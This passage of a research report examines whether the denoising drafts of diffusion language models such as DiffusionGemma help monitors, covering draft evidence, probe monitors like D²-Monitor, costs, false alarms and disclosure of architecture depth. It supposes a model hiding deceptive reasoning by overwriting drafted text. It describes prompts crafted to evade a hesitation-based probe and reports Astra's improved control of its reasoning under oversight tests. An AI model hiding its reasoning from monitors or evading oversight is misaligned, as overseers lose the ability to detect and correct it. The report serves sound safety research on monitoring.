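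The earlier example of counting the squares between 400 and 800 is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues treat DiffusionGemma's change from 9 to 8 as correcting an error. But the squares run from 20² (400) to 28² (784), so there are nine if 400 counts and eight if it doesn't.

A monitor with access to the drafts could see that the answer changed and that the square roots appeared at about the same time, but not why the answer changed. DiffusionGemma may have miscounted and corrected itself, or it may have interpreted "between" as leaving out 400. It may also have subtracted 20 from 28 without considering endpoints. All three would produce much the same sequence of drafts.

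The model sometimes settles on an answer early and then fails to revise it, which Engels and colleagues call "lock-in". This was common when a new answer would have a different number of tokens, because every later token would have to move. They suggest that the model can correct itself only if it stays uncertain about the answer until the reasoning is finished. A monitor could therefore treat a confident answer beside unfinished reasoning in a draft as a sign of a possible error.

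### Two sentences at once

Before settling on a one-digit answer, the model mixed two versions of this reply, so its lists of likely tokens held words from both.

If two sentences differ at ten positions and a reader sees both words at each position, the reader could combine the words in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, only two of which are the model's candidate sentences. In the count of squares, the two versions are easy to separate because one is the other shifted by one place. Two sentences with different content would be harder to separate. The palindrome experiment described earlier involved such a pair, but the researchers knew which sentences to look for.

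Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search, in which a program extends several partial texts and then picks the best. Someone can save and read each of those texts separately, whereas DiffusionGemma keeps only the mixture. The researchers found the implications "somewhat concerning", although in their examples the model used the mixture only to work out spacing.

A single word can also be spread over several positions in a draft. When DiffusionGemma wrote a function about balanced brackets, it predicted "bracket" at a cluster of positions before fixing the word's position. This didn't happen with a number sequence in which each term depends on the one before, because the model couldn't predict more than one term ahead. Drafts may therefore be easier to follow when a problem needs strictly sequential work.

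In a post about the study, Engels, McDougall and colleagues say they still think DiffusionGemma is less algorithmically transparent than comparable autoregressive models. A reader knows which text was available to an autoregressive model when it wrote each token, but within DiffusionGemma's canvas, any token may have influenced any other.

### How replacement removes evidence

The number sequence in which DiffusionGemma had to write "Gold" in place of a final 3 shows how a draft can hold evidence that the finished text lacks. Take the invented sequence 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, in which each term is the sum of the two before it. The correct reply reads:

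5, 8, 1Gold, 21, 34

To get 21, the model has to add 8 and 13, but 13 doesn't appear in the reply. In successful runs, DiffusionGemma often used the 3 in its drafts before replacing it. In some failed runs, "Gold" rose to second or third in the predictions but never replaced the 3.

The 3 was a necessary step in the calculation, but it doesn't appear in the finished text. An autoregressive model that reasons in text would have had to leave some trace of the 13 or do the sum inside the network. Here the loss is harmless because the prompt states the rule, so anyone can turn "1Gold" back into 13. But the same process would also remove content that a reader couldn't restore. A model might draft "the user wants the answer to be B, so choose B", fill in the rest of the canvas under the influence of that sentence, and then replace it with a plausible calculation, so that a monitor reading only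 the final text would see the calculation and miss the sentence it replaced.

Nobody has reported DiffusionGemma doing this. Engels and colleagues propose training a version of the model to plan during denoising and hide the plan from its answer, so that researchers can test whether monitors would notice. Autoregressive models can already leave an influence out of their written reasoning, as the experiments with hints showed. A model that can replace its words can also use some as working notes and then remove them, so the part missing from the final text could be much longer.

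How much of the intermediate drafts is lost from the final text depends on the design. A plain masked model never replaces a token it has kept, so all of those tokens appear in the final text. DiffusionGemma rarely swaps one accepted token for another, but its leading predictions can still influence the canvas even if the sampler never accepts them. Methods that reopen tokens to correct them, such as Yao's, discard far more.

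DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors don't carry over to the next canvas, so a deleted thought can affect later canvases only through the words it helped put in the final text.

### Monitors that read the denoising process

Some monitors use the intermediate steps without turning them into sentences. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, look for signs that a diffusion model has received a harmful request. At each denoising step they average the network's activations over all positions, and a linear probe, the simplest kind of classifier, judges from this average whether the request is safe. The distance dₛ between the activations and the probe's dividing line shows how clear the verdict is at step s. If the distance is less than a threshold τ, the step counts as a hesitation, and the number of hesitations is

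n = Σₛ 1[ |dₛ| < τ ],

where the bracket counts 1 for each step that meets the condition. When n is small, the system takes a majority vote of the probe's verdicts. Otherwise it passes the stretch of steps containing the hesitations to a larger probe. With τ = 0.3 and distances of 0.9, 0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, there are three hesitations, and the larger probe would receive steps 2 to 4.

Hesitation was a good predictor of failure by the simple probe, which scored about 30 points lower on the requests with the most hesitations than on those with the fewest. Attacks, meaning prompts written to get around a model's safety training, made up 64% to 88% of the requests that the system passed on, compared with 47% of the whole dataset.

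Liu and colleagues tested four models from the LLaDA family on two main datasets. WildGuardMix has about 1,700 test prompts, many of them attacks, and ToxicChat has about 5,000 prompts from real conversations. The table gives F1 scores for two of the models. F1 combines the share of harmful requests a monitor finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Liu and colleagues calculate F1 separately for safe and unsafe requests and average the two.

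| Model and data | Linear probe, last step | Linear probe, all steps averaged | Best of eight baselines | D²-Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, WildGuardMix | 86.6 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 89.5 |
| LLaDA-8B, ToxicChat | 76.0 | 77.2 | 87.6 | 90.3 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini, WildGuardMix | 76.1 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 83.5 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini, ToxicChat | 79.8 | 80.8 | 83.9 | 87.4 |

D²-Monitor beat every baseline on all four models, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The intermediate steps contain some extra information about the request, but not much, and reading them accounts for only part of D²-Monitor's advantage over the simplest probe. Averaging all the steps instead of using only the last raised the linear probe's score by about 1.3 points across all models and both datasets, though it slightly lowered the score for LLaDA-1.5 on WildGuardMix. For LLaDA-8B on ToxicChat, the simplest probe scored 76.0 and D²-Monitor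 scored 90.3, but a more flexible probe reached 86.9 using only the last step.

A fine-tuned version of Llama Guard, a language model with a billion parameters that serves as a safety classifier, scored 89.9 on WildGuardMix and 90.4 on ToxicChat. D²-Monitor came close with less than a million parameters, but when Liu and colleagues trained both on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat, it scored 71.6 to 75.3 and Llama Guard scored 80.4. An attacker might also learn to write prompts that cause little hesitation, so that the prompts aren't sent to the larger probe.

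The labels in these datasets describe the user's request, not what the model did in response, so D²-Monitor doesn't show that the denoising process reveals misbehaviour by the model. Liu and colleagues also didn't run the same test on an autoregressive model, which produces a series of activations too, one set for each token.

TraceDet has a different purpose, which is to detect hallucinated answers. *DynHD* (2026), which presents a related detector, explains that TraceDet treats the generation of an answer as a series of actions and selects the steps that best distinguish hallucinations from sound answers. It does this with the information bottleneck, a general principle for compressing data. If T is the whole series, Z the part that the detector keeps and Y the label, the aim is to make

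I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; T)

as large as possible. I stands for the information that two quantities share, and β sets how strongly the method penalises keeping too much. The detector thus learns to ignore steps that don't help it predict the label. DynHD takes another approach, learning how the model's uncertainty normally develops for a given question and then looking for departures from that pattern.

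*TRE* compared TraceDet with its own method on LLaDA and Dream, using three question-answering datasets, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Both methods did significantly better than detectors designed for autoregressive models. TRE matched or beat TraceDet without training. It measures the entropy of each token when the model reveals it, focusing on tokens revealed late.

That success seems to conflict with Asaria and colleagues' finding that DiffusionGemma's entropy did not predict its factual errors. But they had only nine wrong answers and gave early and late tokens equal weight. Timing may matter because, if entropy for a name is still high once the rest of the sentence is in place, the sentence will provide no further context to reduce it.

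D²-Monitor, TraceDet and TRE all work from numbers, and their output doesn't show what the model was doing. They can still be useful, but if one of them raises an alarm, someone has to read the text or the drafts to find out what went wrong.

### The cost of keeping the drafts

Storing the drafts takes little space if the developer keeps only the most probable tokens at each position. DiffusionGemma usually takes 12 to 16 steps per canvas. Keeping eight candidate tokens at each of 256 positions over 12 steps produces about 25,000 entries. If each token and its probability take six bytes together, a canvas needs about 150 kilobytes, and a reply of sixteen canvases needs about 2.4 megabytes.

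Storing the full predictions would take 1.6 gigabytes per canvas and about 26 gigabytes for the whole reply. The predictions assign a probability to each of about 262,000 tokens at every position, which makes some 800 million numbers per canvas, at two bytes each.

Reading the drafts takes more resources than storing them. A 4,000-token reply has 48,000 to 64,000 tokens of drafts, even if the monitor sees only the top prediction at each position. Engels and colleagues expect the drafts to make a monitor's input much longer and more expensive, and they haven't tried giving them to a monitor in a working product. They suggest removing duplicates and tokens that resemble the final text. This would shorten the record considerably, since many positions stay the same from one step to the next, but it could also remove tokens the monitor needs. The filter would keep the 3 in the "Gold" example only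 if it treated the 3 as different from the other digits nearby.

A small probe adds little computation because it reuses the model's existing activations. A developer could run one on every reply and have a language model read the drafts only when the probe flags the reply. Llama Guard did better than the probe on unfamiliar data, which suggests that the probe would miss some cases, and the language model would not read the drafts in those cases.

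### More evidence, more false alarms

Giving a monitor the drafts along with the final text can lower its score, even though the monitor loses no information. Drafts contain words that appear briefly and then disappear, and the monitor has to decide what they mean. If "delete" has a probability of 5% in one draft of a command and is gone from the next, the model may have weighed a destructive action, or it may only have given some probability to common words that fit the position.

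If a monitor had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging any one draft and the drafts were independent, it would wrongly flag 11% of canvases with 12 drafts each. Real drafts resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but the risk grows with the number of drafts. A monitor that reads only the final text, with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would score 0.57 on the measure used by Engels and colleagues. If reading the drafts as well raised its sensitivity to 75% but lowered its specificity to 75%, it would catch more misbehaviour, but its score would fall slightly to 0.56.

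This tradeoff is more attractive for investigating an incident, because a person can spend hours on one case and false leads do little harm. A monitor that has to block actions as they happen is only practical if it raises few false alarms.

Drafts might also become less useful to a monitor if developers trained on them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that training can make written reasoning less informative even when the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning directly. If developers repeatedly changed their training to remove whatever a draft monitor flagged, they might select models whose drafts look harmless. DiffusionGemma's drafts have probably been subject to little of this selection so far, since hardly anyone has used them for monitoring.

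A fairly simple experiment could show whether the extra evidence outweighs the extra noise. Researchers could give the same monitor the same single-canvas replies, once with the final text alone and once with the leading tokens of every draft, and compare the scores. Engels and colleagues list this among their open problems and think monitoring the drafts could make diffusion models more monitorable than similar autoregressive ones. The replies would have to include some real misbehaviour, which their own comparison lacked.

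## Why developers might change the order, and what they could disclose

Developers have turned to diffusion mainly because it is fast. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* presents speed as the main advantage and the ability to revise earlier words as a further benefit. Developers may therefore choose the order in which future models write based more on the cost of running them than on evidence about errors or monitoring.

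### Where the speed comes from

When an autoregressive model serves a single user, much of the processor's capacity goes unused, because fetching the model's weights from memory for each token takes longer than the arithmetic. A diffusion model uses the spare capacity to work on a whole canvas of tokens at once. A DiffusionGemma pass covers 256 positions instead of one, but takes only 3.2 times as long as a Gemma 4 pass.

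On one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, a pass takes 13.56 milliseconds in total and yields an average of 19.74 finished tokens:

19.74 / 0.01356 ≈ 1,456 tokens per second.

Gemma 4 writes 204 tokens per second on the same chip.

Autoregressive models can also generate text faster through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model keeps the draft only up to the first token it rejects, so it still commits to text from left to right. According to the technical report, the best versions yield 3 to 6 tokens per pass. The version timed on Gemma 4 averaged only 1.4 and reached 303 tokens per second, so DiffusionGemma's nearly fivefold lead is over a fairly slow baseline. With 3 to 6 tokens per pass and no added overhead, Gemma 4 would write about 600 to 1,200 tokens per second, and DiffusionGemma would be only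 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast.

The lead also depends on how many people use the model at once. A busy server can fetch the weights once and use them for many requests, which leaves less spare capacity for diffusion to use. At around 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 starts to produce more text in total than DiffusionGemma, although Google DeepMind hadn't yet tuned DiffusionGemma for heavy loads. Diffusion is therefore most attractive for a model on someone's own machine, or for a service where each user needs a very fast reply.

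Speed also depends on the task. DiffusionGemma wrote 1,866 tokens per second on grade-school mathematics and 951 on difficult programming problems. It finished in two or three steps when extracting data as JSON and when fixing a bug in a short program, two examples where most of the output was predictable.

### What the speed costs

DiffusionGemma scores lower than Gemma 4, especially on hard problems. The technical report tested both models in thinking mode, and also tested DiffusionGemma writing from left to right:

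| Measure | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2% | 79.8% | 82.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| Tau2 Retail (customer-service tasks) | 71.5% | 75.4% | 85.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
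| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |
| Average tokens per reply | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |

The first two columns use the same weights, so they help separate the points lost by writing with diffusion from those lost through retraining. On AIME, switching to left-to-right writing recovers 15.1 of the 19.2 points that DiffusionGemma loses to Gemma 4. On LiveCodeBench, it recovers only 2.3 of 8.0, so most of that loss seems to come from the retraining. The comparison doesn't isolate order, because in left-to-right mode the model also writes one token per pass and reasons at greater length.

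According to the technical report, the gap comes from practical choices. Google DeepMind started from an autoregressive model instead of training a diffusion model from scratch, kept the retraining short to save computation, and optimised the result for speed. Inception's Mercury 2 suggests that diffusion can do better. It scored 91.7% on AIME and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, ahead of Gemma 4 on both, while generating about 600 tokens per second. But Inception hasn't published Mercury 2's size, so it may be a larger model.

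Reinforcement learning is harder when a model can write in many orders. The training makes good replies more probable, and the usual methods need to know how probable each reply was. For an autoregressive model, that is the product of its token probabilities. A plain masked model could have filled in the same n tokens in n! different orders, even one at a time, and the probability of the reply is a sum over all of them:

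p(x) = Σ_σ p(x, σ),

where σ is an order. Ten tokens already have 3,628,800 possible orders. Developers therefore have to estimate the sum, find a method that avoids it, or restrict the order, as JustGRPO does by making LLaDA write from left to right during training.

Google DeepMind trained DiffusionGemma with reinforcement learning and "sampler distillation", which teaches the model to produce in a few steps what would otherwise take many. This raised its average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by 10 points and increased the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20. It also made replies almost half as long, so a monitor has less reasoning and fewer drafts to read.

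### Models that can write both ways

The technical report suggests sending each request to whichever mode suits it. Based on the averages in the table, a reply takes about 2.7 seconds by diffusion and 25 seconds from left to right. If a developer sent the hardest fifth of requests to the left-to-right mode, the average reply would take about 7 seconds.

Gemma 4 with speculative decoding also takes about 24 seconds per reply and scores higher than DiffusionGemma's left-to-right mode. A developer who can run two models would do better to send the hard requests to Gemma 4. A hybrid still has an advantage when memory is scarce, because it needs only one set of weights.

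The Nemotron models offer another compromise. They can draft by diffusion and then check the draft from left to right, which gains some of diffusion's speed while still committing tokens in printed order.

A developer could also switch a model to left-to-right writing for riskier requests, where monitoring matters most. Researchers would first have to show that the same model is easier to monitor in that mode.

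### What developers could test and report

A developer who compares designs only by speed and benchmark scores ignores whether people can follow the model's reasoning. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany a model's release) and use them in decisions about training and deployment. It also asked them to record in the system card any decision to go ahead with a new architecture whose reasoning people couldn't monitor.

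The paper would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a large improvement in a model's alignment. It warns that a firm commitment to preserve today's form of reasoning could rule out better safety methods. A problem with its proposal is that a system card appears only after the developer has paid for the training.

Engels and colleagues hope developers will keep running tests like theirs on future models, to detect any loss of transparency. For each new diffusion model, a developer would let only a few tokens pass between steps, see whether benchmark scores drop, check that those tokens make sense, and run the monitorability tests.

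These tests also need a trained model, and their results depend on the tasks. Sheffield and colleagues point out that it is unclear which tasks a monitorability test should include, or how hard testers should push a model to evade the monitor. Engels and colleagues' comparison, for instance, contained no misbehaviour for a monitor to catch.

Opaque serial depth avoids both problems, because under Sheffield and colleagues' stricter rule a developer can calculate it before training. A hybrid such as DiffusionGemma would have a separate depth for each mode, so a report would have to give both.

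Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to do three things:

- **Report depth.** Companies would publish the approximate range of depths across their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and have an outside body verify it.
- **Share evidence on monitorability.** Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and report publicly, perhaps every six months. The tests could include giving a model a secret harmful task and training it to avoid detection, in case it was hiding its ability.
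- **Publish a policy.** Each company would say which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one is safe to use, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

One objection to disclosure is that architectures are trade secrets. Redwood Research concedes that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies it. The proposal limits what they would reveal. Verifiers could interview employees without seeing the architecture, provided that employees had a way to report false statements. A company could also give its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated by the same published method. That would reveal less than a description of the design, though competitors would still know from a sudden tenfold rise that something had changed.

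Such a multiple means little unless companies agree on what counts as readable, since DiffusionGemma's figure depends mostly on that choice.

Measuring depth misses reasoning that later training has garbled, and it can also miss communication between AI agents. Agents that share stored activations instead of text can exchange information that people can't read, while increasing depth only slightly. Redwood Research therefore also suggests tracking how capable models are without written reasoning, relative to their overall ability.

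These rules cover general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, so they would exclude most of today's diffusion models. DiffusionGemma falls well short of that standard. The rules would apply if a leading company built a much more capable diffusion model, even one it used only internally.

### The statement about Astra's depth

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. In this design, some layers run several times on their own output before the model writes a token. Neither that report nor OpenAI's reply described Astra as a diffusion model. Diffusion models also make repeated passes through the network, but a looped transformer can still write from left to right, and its loops needn't produce a draft that people can read.

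Developers have commercial reasons to use this design. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that looped transformers have matched standard ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Hiding part of the reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Several of the experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

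OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X within hours that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) reproduces his post. Sheffield and colleagues cite his statement as an informal use of the same idea as opaque serial depth.

The statement rules out a model that loops hundreds of times before writing a word, but it allows some looping. For example, if GPT-4 and a new model each had 100 layers, the new model could run 25 of its layers five times and the other 75 once, for a total of 200 layer runs, and stay within the limit.

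OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into an absolute depth. Pachocki's post didn't say how OpenAI measured depth, and it covered only current models. By Redwood Research's standard, the post lacked a published method, an open model for comparison and outside verification.

Even so, the clarification changed some people's minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, had called the report "very bad if true" but called the clarification "great news". Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, thanked Pachocki but warned that other companies might go further, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. The policy writer Dean Ball compared the episode to arguing about companies' finances on social media instead of reading audited accounts, and called for laws to establish audits of AI developers.

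Astra also shows that a reassuring depth figure isn't enough to establish that a model can be monitored. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In one test of how well models can control what their reasoning contains, with reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Pachocki's figure is right, monitorability fell sharply without a large increase in depth.

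Days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave three reasons for the decline, none of them architectural: models are getting better at controlling their written reasoning, they are getting better at doing without it, and that reasoning is increasingly mixed with communication that developers have to supervise. *Astra is hard to monitor* says greater ability probably doesn't explain the whole decline, which was larger than earlier trends suggested, and lists recurrent depth among the other possible causes. Outsiders can't determine what caused the decline without the kind of evidence that Redwood Research asks companies to share.

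Pachocki's essay also called for mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI has since proposed shared rules under which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before going beyond agreed levels of capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. It also reports that OpenAI hasn't said what level would be good enough or how a developer would prove that its model meets it.
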